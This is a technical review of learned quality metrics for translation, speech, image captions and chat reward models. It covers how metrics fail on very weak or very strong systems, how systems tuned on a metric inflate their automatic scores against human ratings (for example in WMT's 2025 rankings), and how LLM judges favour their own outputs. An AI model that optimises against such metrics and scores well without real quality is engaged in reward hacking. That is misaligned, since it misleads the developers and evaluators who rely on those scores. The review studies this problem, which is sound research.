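| CometKiwi-XL | 0.071 | 56.6% |

Kanojia and colleagues conclude that XCOMET and CometKiwi break down among top candidates, but the correlations exaggerate the contrast with MetricX-24 because they pool seven language pairs. The best Icelandic translations averaged 83.4 ESA points and the best Czech–German ones 98.7. MetricX-24 also gave the Icelandic translations worse scores, whereas CometKiwi-XL gave them better ones (0.647 against 0.550). A metric can therefore do well on this test by learning which languages get worse translations. The three metrics are within 2.4 percentage points of each other at ordering pairs, and none is much better than chance.

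### Very weak systems

WMT's annotators mostly rate competitive systems, so the training data for metrics contains few very bad translations. The Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC), run in 2023 and 2024, tests metrics on low- and medium-quality output. The 2024 edition added empty translations, wrong or mixed languages, and regional language variants.

WMT's annotators also rated an MSLC system in 2024. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports an average MQM penalty of 13.46 for the system's English–German translations, compared with 5.07 for the next-worst system and 1.58 for the best. Ranking such a system last should be easy, but giving its translations sensible scores is harder. Those scores matter to a developer who uses a metric to follow a new system from its first, poor versions onwards.

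Tan and Monz report that ReMedy is better than other metrics at evaluating low-quality translations. Training on pairs may not be the reason, since ReMedy also uses a different pretrained model from its competitors. In the test of Remedy-R on deliberately bad translations, models of different sizes gave very different results even though they were trained with the same kind of reward.

Some regression metrics also handle particular failures well. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) found that CometKiwi-XL gave untranslated source texts an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.55 for the human references. Replacing the first quarter of each reference with source text lowered the score to 0.46. Deleting that quarter instead gave the same score, so the metric penalized copied text about as much as missing text.

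### Translations by large language models

Most of the ratings used to train today's metrics are for systems built only to translate. WMT's 2024 metrics task tested whether the metrics also work on translations by general-purpose language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Expert annotators rated the translations under MQM in three language pairs. The table gives selected averages over the system-level and segment-level tests.

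| Metric | Type | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | learned | 0.721 |
| XCOMET | learned | 0.719 |
| GEMBA-ESA | prompted language model | 0.711 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.688 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | learned, sees only the translation | 0.650 |
| BERTScore | embedding similarity | 0.617 |
| chrF | surface overlap | 0.608 |
| BLEU | surface overlap | 0.589 |

Freitag and colleagues conclude that learned metrics still work on language models' translations. Even COMET-22, whose WMT training ratings date from 2017 to 2019, scored well above chrF. But the sentinel metric, which can't check whether a translation is accurate, also beat BERTScore and chrF, so a metric can get a high average on this test without capturing the meaning of the source.

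Some developers have since stopped relying on learned metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), on Cohere's translation model, cites research finding that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. Cohere saw the same in its internal tests and now uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. WMT's 2025 results were also unfavorable to learned metrics, but they suggest that the main problem at system level came from systems tuned on metrics, not from language models in general.

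### How a metric chooses translations

A translation system can produce many translations of the same sentence. The simplest way to choose among them with a metric is reranking:

1. The system generates several candidate translations.
2. A reference-free metric scores each candidate.
3. The program keeps the candidate with the highest score.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding works with metrics that need a reference, even though no human reference exists yet. It uses the other candidates instead:

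1. The system generates several candidates.
2. The metric scores each candidate once against every other candidate, as if that other candidate were the reference.
3. The program averages each candidate's scores and keeps the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose the candidates are "The dog ran outside", "The dog ran out" and "The dog stayed inside". The metric gives the first and second a score of 90 against each other, the first and third 40, and the second and third 30. The averages are 65, 60 and 35, so the program keeps "The dog ran outside". MBR favours translations that resemble many others, on the assumption that the system is more often right than wrong. Comparing each of 20 candidates with the other 19 takes 380 scores per sentence.

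A developer can also use a metric during training, either to select training examples or to reward the system for high-scoring translations. Rewards gradually make the system more likely to produce whatever the metric scores highly.

Choosing translations with a quality metric can produce real improvements. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people rated translations chosen this way above those from ordinary decoding. The improvement is hard to measure, though, because the metric used to choose the translations can't give an unbiased estimate of their quality.

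### Why selection finds the metric's mistakes

The top-scoring candidate usually gets its score partly because it is a good translation and partly because the metric overrates it. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error each have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring of 20 candidates will score 13.2 points above a typical candidate, but its true quality will be only 6.6 points higher.

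The exaggeration is greater for a strong system, whose candidates are all about equally good. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score 10.1 points above average but be only 1.4 points better.

A metric's errors are also larger on unfamiliar translations. The metric is trained only on human ratings of the kinds of translation that past systems produced. Its scores for other kinds are extrapolations, and some will be far too high. An ordinary system rarely produces these overrated translations, so they hardly affect its average score. But searching for the highest-scoring translation favours them, and training a system on the metric makes it produce them more often.

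Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this property to look for weaknesses in COMET. They selected translations between English and German by MBR decoding with COMET and examined the errors. COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. These errors may change only a word or a digit, so a translation can be fluent and close to the reference yet give the wrong date or person. Training COMET on additional artificial examples didn't fully remove the weakness.

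### Fluent Russian instead of Kazakh

Kanojia and colleagues came across a more obvious failure while selecting their machine-made references. Seven models, most with several prompts, translated 3,277 documents. The researchers ranked each document's candidates by MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL and kept the one with the best average rank. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay.

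Of the 198 English–Kazakh documents, 54 got a translation in the wrong language, almost always Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 did, mostly in Ukrainian. A reference-free metric normally receives only the source and the translation, not the language the user asked for, so it can score a good Russian translation higher than a mediocre Kazakh one.

MBR decoding still left 87 translations in the wrong language. The researchers used it to choose among the top three candidates for each document, scoring each candidate with COMET against the other two. If two of the three are in Russian, each raises the other's score.

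The final selection method avoided wrong-language output, but it still had trouble selecting the best translations. TranslateGemma, an open model with 27 billion parameters, supplied 809 of the references, more than GPT-5.5 (764). When WMT's annotators rated the references, those from the strongest models matched the best competing systems, but others were up to 17 ESA points worse. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some of the candidate systems on the same families of metrics used in the selection.

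### Metric interference

Metric interference is Pombal and colleagues' term for using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. In one experiment, the translation model Tower-v2-7B generated 20 candidates per sentence, and MBR decoding used a metric to select one. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The table shows the English–Chinese results. Higher scores are better except for MetricX, which predicts an error penalty.

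| Translations chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 | 1.42 |

Translations selected with a metric scored highest on that same metric. Selection by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered BLEURT slightly and chrF by 3.48. In ordinary comparisons, a COMET gain of more than one point would mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues caution that this rule probably overestimates the improvement here.

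Neither the drop in chrF nor the improvement in MetricX proves that the translations got better or worse. A correct translation can score low on chrF because it uses different words from the reference. MetricX learned from much the same human ratings as COMET, so both may overrate the same translations.

The researchers checked this against human ratings from WMT's 2024 English–Chinese task. They compared a larger Tower model, whose translations had been chosen with COMET, with four systems that had not used COMET. COMET gave the Tower model a larger advantage than the human ratings did. A similar comparison with GPT-4, which had not used COMET, did not show this distortion. The systems also differ in other ways, but the result matches the researchers' comparison of COMET with chrF.

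Using a metric to filter training data had a milder effect. The researchers trained a small model on 80,000 examples selected from 10 million, either at random or by a metric. Filtering with CometKiwi raised the model's CometKiwi score by 5.2 points over random selection, and filtering with MetricX raised it by 4.3, so most of the gain didn't depend on filtering and scoring with the same metric. Filtering with CometKiwi also raised chrF.

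Prompted language models can interfere in the same way. For Chinese–English, selecting with the judge model Prometheus 2 raised its own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

A judge may also overrate translations by its own model. *Hy-MT3* scores translation systems with TransRubric, which averages the ratings of two judge models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. Among models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first by almost two points. When GPT-OSS-120B judged instead, DeepSeek fell to fourth place, 0.57 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. This fits self-preference, but the two evaluations also used different instructions, and no human ratings show which ranking is right.

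Evaluating a tuned system with a different metric helps only if the two metrics don't make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues instead propose MintAdjust, which learns how the scores of a metric such as COMET normally relate to those of several other metrics, based on systems that weren't tuned on COMET. For a tuned system, it replaces the COMET score with one predicted from the other metrics' scores. On WMT's 2024 data, MintAdjust ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs. It requires no human ratings, but it can't correct a bias that all the metrics share.

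### WMT's automatic and human rankings in 2025

Interference can affect public rankings, such as the one for WMT's 2025 translation task. Before the human evaluation, the organisers ranked the systems with AutoRank, which usually combines three learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi) with the judgements of two prompted language models. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and warns that systems tuned on these metrics could get inflated scores.

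Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in AutoRank for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA, a prompting method that AutoRank also uses. The table shows how annotators ranked it in some of the pairs where AutoRank put it first. A range means that the differences between neighbouring systems weren't statistically significant. The human reference is ranked as a competitor.

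| Translation from English into | Human rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT's score | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

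Other systems also ranked differently under AutoRank and human evaluation. For Japanese, In2x had the second-best AutoRank score, but annotators placed it between 9th and 16th. For Chinese, Claude 4 ranked 12th by AutoRank among the 18 systems that people rated, but annotators placed it between 2nd and 5th.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on metrics may explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall. They saw similar shifts for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking. But among systems that met WMT's limits on size and openness, Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best in ten language pairs. Its training may therefore have improved its translations while inflating its automatic scores even more.

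Dialect probably also contributed to the Arabic result, because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1 in Arabic, while both prompted judges scored GPT-4.1 higher. One of those judges was GPT-4.1 itself. The other, Command A, gave its highest score to Algharb, which annotators scored at 3.2 points. Japanese is a better example of the gap because the organisers report no dialect problem for it.

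AutoRank also helped decide which systems people would rate, so inflated scores could keep a better system out of the human evaluation. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all the systems.

### How much did tuned systems hurt the metrics?

Lavie and colleagues tested this by recalculating WMT's 2025 system-level results without the translation systems that might have been tuned on metrics. The remaining systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table shows the average soft pairwise accuracy.

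| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET-22 trailed chrF by 8.0 percentage points on the full set but by only 1.6 on a set made up largely of language models' translations, so its poor overall result can't be blamed on language models in general.

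The sentinel improved most, although developers are unlikely to have tuned their systems on it. It was trained on some of the same ratings as COMET, so it may also give high scores to translations that COMET overrates. Alternatively, the excluded systems may have written in the wrong dialect or script more often, which would make the remaining systems easier to rank. Lavie and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations, but they advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

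### Tests with deliberate errors

Researchers can find a metric's weaknesses before a tuned system exposes them by writing translations with known errors and checking whether the metric scores them below correct ones. ACES, a collection of such tests from 2022, covers 68 kinds of error, from small changes in spelling to mistakes that only someone with real-world knowledge would notice. The ACES paper recommends combining metrics with different strengths and relying more on the source and less on word overlap with the reference.

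WMT also invites researchers to submit tests of this kind, which it calls challenge sets. In 2025, some metrics failed these tests by giving high scores to fluent but irrelevant text, showing gender bias, or giving unstable scores to very poor translations. The metrics' scores also agreed poorly with human judgments on languages with little training data.

One way to deal with such weaknesses is to add artificial bad examples to a metric's training data, as MetricX's developers had done before the 2025 test. They had already used empty translations to train MetricX-23, and for MetricX-24 they added fluent translations of unrelated sentences and translations with missing content. They report that the changes improved results on a set of artificial errors and on WMT's 2023 ratings.

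These examples didn't stop MetricX-24 from choosing the wrong language. When Kanojia and colleagues selected translations by MetricX-24 alone, with a tie-break for near-equal scores, the language identifier flagged 162 documents. They fixed this outside the metric by subtracting a penalty from a candidate's score if the identifier detected the wrong language:

new score = standardised metric score − 3 × identifier's confidence

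If the language identifier is 90% sure that a translation meant to be in Kazakh is in Russian, the penalty lowers the translation's score by 2.7 standard deviations. The penalty reduced the number of flagged documents to zero and worsened the average MetricX score by only 0.05 on its 25-point scale, but it also penalised correct Indonesian translations that the identifier mistook for Malay.

Artificial examples can train a metric to detect errors that its developers have thought of, but optimising a system for that metric can produce other errors. It therefore makes sense to inspect a tuned system's translations by hand, even if the metric has passed every challenge set.

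### Do metrics trained on pairs resist optimisation better?

The experiments on interference don't show whether pairwise training makes a metric harder to exploit, because the learned metrics involved were trained by regression. This is true of COMET-22 and BLEURT, which Pombal and colleagues used for MBR decoding, and of the learned metrics in AutoRank. Tan and Monz have used ReMedy as a training target for a translation system, but that doesn't show that it is harder to exploit.

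There is little reason to expect pairwise training to have a large advantage over regression in reranking. Pairwise training mainly keeps a metric from learning how hard each source is to translate. Reranking compares only translations of the same source, so a regression metric's bias about the source cancels out anyway. The biases that matter in reranking concern the translation itself, such as its length or fluency, and a metric can learn those from either pairs or scores.

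Pairs need no numerical scores, so they may make it easier to correct a metric's weakness after someone has found it. If a system gets high scores for translations with wrong dates, a developer can pair each one with a corrected copy. But Amrhein and Sennrich's results suggest that adding such examples to the training data may not be enough.

A fair test would use two metrics that differ only in whether they were trained by regression or on pairs. Researchers would use each metric to choose from the same candidate translations or to train a copy of the same translation system, and people would then rate the results. The metric whose gains matched the human ratings more closely would be more resistant to this kind of optimization.

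## Does the same pattern appear in speech, images and chat assistants?

Developers of speech, image and chat systems also train metrics on human judgements. Speech evaluation is the most similar to translation evaluation, because listeners usually rate clips one at a time on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). A clip's average rating is its mean opinion score (MOS), and a learned speech metric predicts that average from the audio.

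### Listeners stretch the scale

A clip's score depends on what else the listeners hear. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, using BVCC, a dataset of rated clips from 187 systems, mostly speech synthesisers and voice converters from 2008 onwards. They ranked the systems by their original scores and ran four new listening tests, limited to the top 50, 25, 12 and 6 percent respectively.

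The smallest test contained only the top 11 systems. None of their clips had received a 1 in the original test, but many did in this one, and the lowest-ranked system fell by 1.28 points. This is range-equalising bias, the tendency of listeners to use the whole scale for whatever range of quality a test contains. The effect was only partial, since high ratings remained more common than low ones.

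Some of these systems may have earned their place by luck, but each had about 304 ratings in the original test, so luck can explain only a small part of a 1.28-point drop.

The narrow test was better at distinguishing good systems. Scores differed significantly in 25 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems, compared with two in the original test. The ranking changed a lot, with a Spearman correlation of 0.31 between old and new scores, but the two pairs that already differed significantly kept their order.

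The same bias may explain why published ratings of the speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these tests aren't directly comparable, but scores would fall in this way if the competing systems improved.

A regression metric trained on several listening tests therefore gets conflicting targets, because the same clip might average 3.0 in one test and 3.8 in another. *Unseen but not Unknown* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) keeps regression but adds a module of about 1,000 parameters, called an Aligner, during training. The Aligner converts the metric's score to the scale of the test the clip came from, so the metric itself can learn one common scale.

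They trained three metrics on nine datasets and tested them on nine others. The Aligner significantly raised the correlation with listeners' ratings on eight of the unseen datasets for NISQA, a small metric, and on five for a much larger one built on the pretrained speech model wav2vec 2.0. A uniform change of scale doesn't affect correlation, so the metrics must have learned more about quality once the Aligner reduced the conflict between tests.

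### UTMOS and its tolerance

Saeki, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *UTMOS*, describe a speech metric that combines regression with a pairwise loss:

loss = max(0, |(s₁ − s₂) − (ŝ₁ − ŝ₂)| − α)

s₁ and s₂ are the human scores of two clips, ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ are the predicted scores, and α is a tolerance of 0.5. Saeki and colleagues rescale the ratings from 1 to 5 onto −1 to 1, so the tolerance equals one point on the original scale.

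If listeners rate two clips 4 and 2, a difference of 1 after rescaling, the loss is zero for any predicted difference between 0.5 and 1.5. A predicted difference of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.2, and one of 1.8 gives a loss of 0.3. Like PEAR's loss, this loss penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow. The paper calls α a margin, but raising it makes the loss more lenient, the opposite of raising the margin in a hinge loss.

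Saeki and colleagues like this loss because it penalises the metric for putting two clips in the wrong order, but with a tolerance of 0.5 it doesn't always do so. If listeners give two clips 3.5 and 3.0, the target difference is 0.25, and the loss is zero for any predicted difference from −0.25 to 0.75, so the metric can score the worse clip higher without a penalty. WMT's 25-point threshold also ignores the order of close pairs, but UTMOS is at least trained not to score them far apart.

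UTMOS compares all the clips in a training batch, even when they contain different sentences. These comparisons leave only one constant free, which is added to every clip's score, whereas a loss on same-source pairs leaves a separate constant free for each source. The regression loss in UTMOS fixes the shared constant.

The table shows what happened when Saeki and colleagues removed parts of the method. The figures are Spearman correlations with listeners' rankings of whole systems, averaged over five training runs.

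| Version | English test, mostly familiar systems | Chinese test, few training ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.925 | 0.972 |
| Without the pairwise loss | 0.930 | 0.957 |
| Without the regression loss | 0.929 | not tested |
| Without listener identities | 0.933 | 0.944 |

The choice of loss made little difference on the English test. The pairwise loss helped on the Chinese test, but that test has only 26 systems, so a few changes of rank could produce the difference. The training data also included 136 rated clips from the same Chinese listening test and extra ratings the team had collected, so the test conditions weren't completely new.

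Listener identities helped more on the Chinese test. During training, UTMOS receives an identifier for the person who gave each rating, so it can learn that one listener is strict and another lenient. To score a new clip, it uses an artificial "mean listener". Translation metrics usually lack this input and rely on z-normalisation or pairing to remove differences in strictness.

Speech metrics may also have a shortcut like source difficulty in translation. Saeki and colleagues noticed that MOS correlated strongly with the words spoken in the clips. BVCC's clips come from many past competitions, so a sentence can indicate which competition a clip came from and how good that competition's systems were. Pairing clips of different sentences doesn't remove this shortcut.

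### Pairs against regression in speech

In speech, the best-matched comparison of the two training methods favours pairs more strongly than the comparisons in translation do. In *From Scores to Preferences*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the audio model Qwen2-Audio to score clips, once with the Bradley–Terry loss and once with squared error on the MOS. The training settings were otherwise the same. They repeated the comparison with a model that describes the clip's quality in writing before scoring it. The table shows how often each version ordered two clips correctly.

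| Model | Test | Bradley–Terry | Squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | all datasets | 80.0% | 75.8% | 4.2 |
| Score only | unseen dataset | 77.7% | 72.2% | 5.5 |
| Description, then score | all datasets | 78.8% | 77.0% | 1.8 |
| Description, then score | unseen dataset | 75.7% | 73.7% | 2.0 |

Training on pairs beat regression in every row, by more than PEAR's lead of about one point. The test consists entirely of pairs, which suits the Bradley–Terry loss. Regression was also at a disadvantage because it had to predict MOS directly across five training datasets with different scales, whereas both items in each pair came from the same dataset. Cao and colleagues give this difference as a likely reason for the gap. Adding an Aligner to the regression version would show how much of the gap remains once the scales agree.

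*SCOREQ* (2024) also reports better results from training on comparisons than from training with squared error, across 11 test sets. It uses a triplet loss like COMET-RANK's, but with a margin that adapts to the clips. The metric's internal representations followed quality more closely with this loss than with squared error, which made them group clips partly by the type of damage, such as noise or an echo.

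Pairs with close scores are a problem here too. Cao and colleagues kept every pair with unequal scores, and even their best model misordered at least 40% of the closest pairs. Some of those labels must be wrong, so we can't use the error rate to judge how well the model detects small audible differences.

Fan and Williamson (2026) investigated this problem in *PrefSQA* using pairs whose correct order they knew. They mixed clean speech with background noise at two levels and labelled the less noisy clip as better. Three of the metrics they compared had accuracies within 1.7 percentage points of each other on every set of pairs made from mean opinion scores (MOS). On the artificial pairs, the accuracies of these three metrics ranged from 85.9% to 96.3% when both clips had the same words, and from 81.1% to 90.4% when the words differed.

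Fan and Williamson conclude that noisy labels hide real differences between metrics. That is plausible, but their artificial pairs also test a narrower skill. A metric can judge the level of background noise very well without being any better at judging a synthetic voice. On SpeechJudge, which uses direct human preferences, an older metric scored 70.4% and their full model scored 68.2%.

### New listening tests

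In *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained metrics on BVCC and applied them to three other listening tests. They then trained each metric further on a third of the clips from the new test. The table gives clip-level results for a metric built on the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model.

| New test | Spearman, before | Spearman, after | Squared error, before | Squared error, after |
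|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, "human or machine?" | 0.491 | 0.558 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| Chinese synthesis | 0.559 | 0.840 | 3.67 | 0.36 |
| Japanese synthesis | 0.423 | 0.667 | 1.20 | 0.35 |

On BVCC's own test clips, the correlation was 0.866. Before further training, the metric still ordered the Chinese clips moderately well, but its scores were typically off by about 1.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5 (a squared error of 3.67). Training on about 450 rated Chinese clips fixed most of this problem.

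Results improved least on the English test. Its listeners had judged whether a voice was human rather than how good it sounded, and most clips had only one rating, so even a perfect metric would have agreed poorly with the ratings. Clips from unfamiliar systems were the hardest to score in all the new tests except the Japanese one, where each "new" system combined familiar parts.

Later work suggests that this weakness persists. In 2023, the VoiceMOS Challenge, a yearly competition for speech metrics, had teams predict ratings before most of them existed. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (Huang, 2025) reports that no team had a single model that did well on all three of French speech, converted singing and noisy Chinese speech. *WTMOS* (2026) held out one dataset at a time from a collection of 19 and still found a performance gap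 between familiar and unfamiliar data.

*The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test of the listeners' scale. Teams received ratings from three separate listening tests, each with clips at a single sampling rate (16, 24 or 48 kHz), and had to predict the ratings from a fourth test that mixed all three rates. The 16 kHz clips, which lack the highest frequencies, caused the largest errors in both score and rank. A clip that sounds good among other 16 kHz clips may sound dull beside a 48 kHz one.

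Pairing wouldn't solve this problem. Pairs built within each of the three tests never compare a 16 kHz clip with a 48 kHz one, so they don't show how listeners would rank the two. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only 20 combinations of system and sampling rate, and participants questioned whether the task was well designed.

### The best speech systems

Speech metrics also struggle to rank strong systems. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) used Cooper and Yamagishi's new ratings of the best BVCC systems to simulate the situation of a developer whose next model should be better than all earlier ones. Several teams beat the baseline, but Huang reports that the metrics predicted the new ratings much less well than the original BVCC ratings did.

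The old ratings did better on the same narrow range of quality, so the systems' closeness in quality can't alone explain the metrics' poor results. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) cites a second study that found the same weakness.

One response is to collect comparisons directly. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026) asked teams to predict both ordinary ratings and listeners' comparisons of clips from six speech-enhancement systems. Most teams beat the baselines in every track, but that doesn't show that their metrics would work on other systems.

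### Image captions without ratings

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *UMIC*, trained a metric for image captions without any human ratings. They took a human-written caption, damaged a copy of it, and used a hinge loss to make the original score at least 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The damage took four forms:

- replacing 30% of the words, choosing only nouns, verbs and adjectives
- using the caption of another image, often a similar one
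- repeating or deleting words
- changing the word order

The table compares UMIC with the pretrained model it started from. The first three rows show Kendall correlations with human scores, and the last shows the share of each model's choices that match people's.

| Test | Pretrained model | UMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 0.431 | 0.468 |
| Composite | 0.554 | 0.561 |
| CapEval1k | 0.299 | 0.328 |
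| PASCAL50s | 84.7% | 85.1% |

The gains are modest, because the pretrained model could already detect whether a caption matched an image. In one example, a system captioned a photo of two giraffes "three giraffes standing in a field of grass". People rated the caption 0.20. The pretrained model scored it 0.77, and the training that produced UMIC lowered the score to 0.35.

UMIC is trained without ratings, so it can't overfit to the annotators' units or strictness. Human scores still influenced it indirectly, because Lee and colleagues chose the types of damage after studying the 100 lowest-rated captions in each of Flickr8k and Composite. They also tested UMIC on both datasets, so the results on CapEval1k, which they collected themselves, are better evidence that the method works on other captions.

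The fixed margin is also the same for every error, however severe. A caption with one wrong noun and a caption for a completely different image both have to score 0.2 below the original. With human judgements, the metric could learn which error is worse.

### A margin with a cap

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *LL-Bench*, use such judgements to train LL-Score, a metric for restored photos. Various models removed blur, rain, noise and other defects from 2,469 photos. Experts saw all the restored versions of a photo side by side, about 12 on average, and ranked them. LL-Score learns from pairs of these versions with a Bradley–Terry loss that includes a margin:

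margin = (rank of the worse − rank of the better) / τ, limited to between 0 and m

The ranks are averages over several experts, where 1 is the best. The constant τ sets how quickly the margin grows, and m is the cap. With τ = 2 and m = 3, for example, versions two places apart get a margin of 1. Versions ten places apart would get 5, but the cap reduces this to 3.

The cap limits how hard training pushes apart two images that are already easy to distinguish. If the metric scores the better of those last two images 3 points higher, the gradient would still be 88% of its maximum with a margin of 5, compared with 50% under the cap. Without the cap, such easy pairs could take up much of the training, and an expert who dragged an image to the wrong end of the list could create a very large false margin.

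The margin has a lower limit of 0 because the experts' overall preference can disagree with their average ranks. A negative margin in those cases would reduce the penalty for putting the pair in the wrong order.

Ranks remove the units of a rating scale, but they make the margin depend on which models took part, much as a MOS depends on the other clips in the test. If five more models produce restorations that fall between two existing ones, the gap between those two grows by five places, although neither image has changed. The cap limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

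LL-Score agreed with the experts better than existing metrics on most kinds of restoration. For rain removal, its Spearman correlation was 0.73, against 0.49 for the next best metric. But it had learned from rankings in the same dataset, so this comparison can't show how much the margin helped or how well LL-Score works on photos from elsewhere.

### Reward models for chat assistants

A reward model is a learned metric that scores an assistant's responses, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to raise those scores. The risks of tuning a translation system on a metric therefore also apply to every assistant trained this way.

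Meta used a rating-dependent margin for its Llama 2 assistants in 2023. Annotators chose the better of two responses and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or about the same. Meta included a margin for each rating in the Bradley–Terry loss. It tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, respectively, and a set three times as large.

Both sets of margins raised the helpfulness model's overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The gain was largest, between one and two points, for pairs in which annotators had called one response significantly better. The larger margins did not improve overall accuracy further and tended to split the scores into a high and a low group. ReMedy's rating margin also had a small effect, so evidence from both fields suggests that knowing the size of a preference helps little beyond knowing its direction, at least when the size enters the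 loss as a margin.

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 2024 paper from Nvidia, compares ratings with preferences for chat. The researchers collected both kinds of judgement for the same responses, which removes the main flaw in many translation comparisons. Neither kind had a clear advantage. Their best reward model learned from ratings first and then from preferences. In the second stage, the strength of each preference multiplied the loss instead of setting a margin, so strong preferences counted for more without requiring a particular gap between the scores.

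This result differs from the speech comparison, where pairwise training did better than regression by up to 5.5 points. One possible reason is that Nvidia's ratings came from a single project with one set of instructions, so the regression model wasn't trained on a mix of scales.

Reward models also become less reliable as assistants change. Meta collected new preferences on its latest assistant before each round of training, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on. In 2025, *RewardBench 2* tested existing reward models on new prompts and found that they scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop may come from the format, because most questions in the new test involve picking the best of four responses instead of the better of two, so random guessing gets 25% instead of 50%.

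### What recurs and what remains untested

The annotators' scale is also a problem in speech. The evidence is stronger there than in translation because Cooper and Yamagishi had people rate the same systems again alongside different ones. Speech metrics also lose accuracy on new tests and when comparing the best systems. The advantage of training on pairs is less consistent. It is large in speech when the ratings come from several tests, but it disappears in Nvidia's matched comparison for chat.

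Two questions from translation remain open in these fields. None of these studies trained a metric on transcripts alone to measure how much of a speech metric's accuracy comes from recognising the sentence. They also didn't test whether a pair-trained metric stays more reliable than a matched regression metric when systems are optimised against it.
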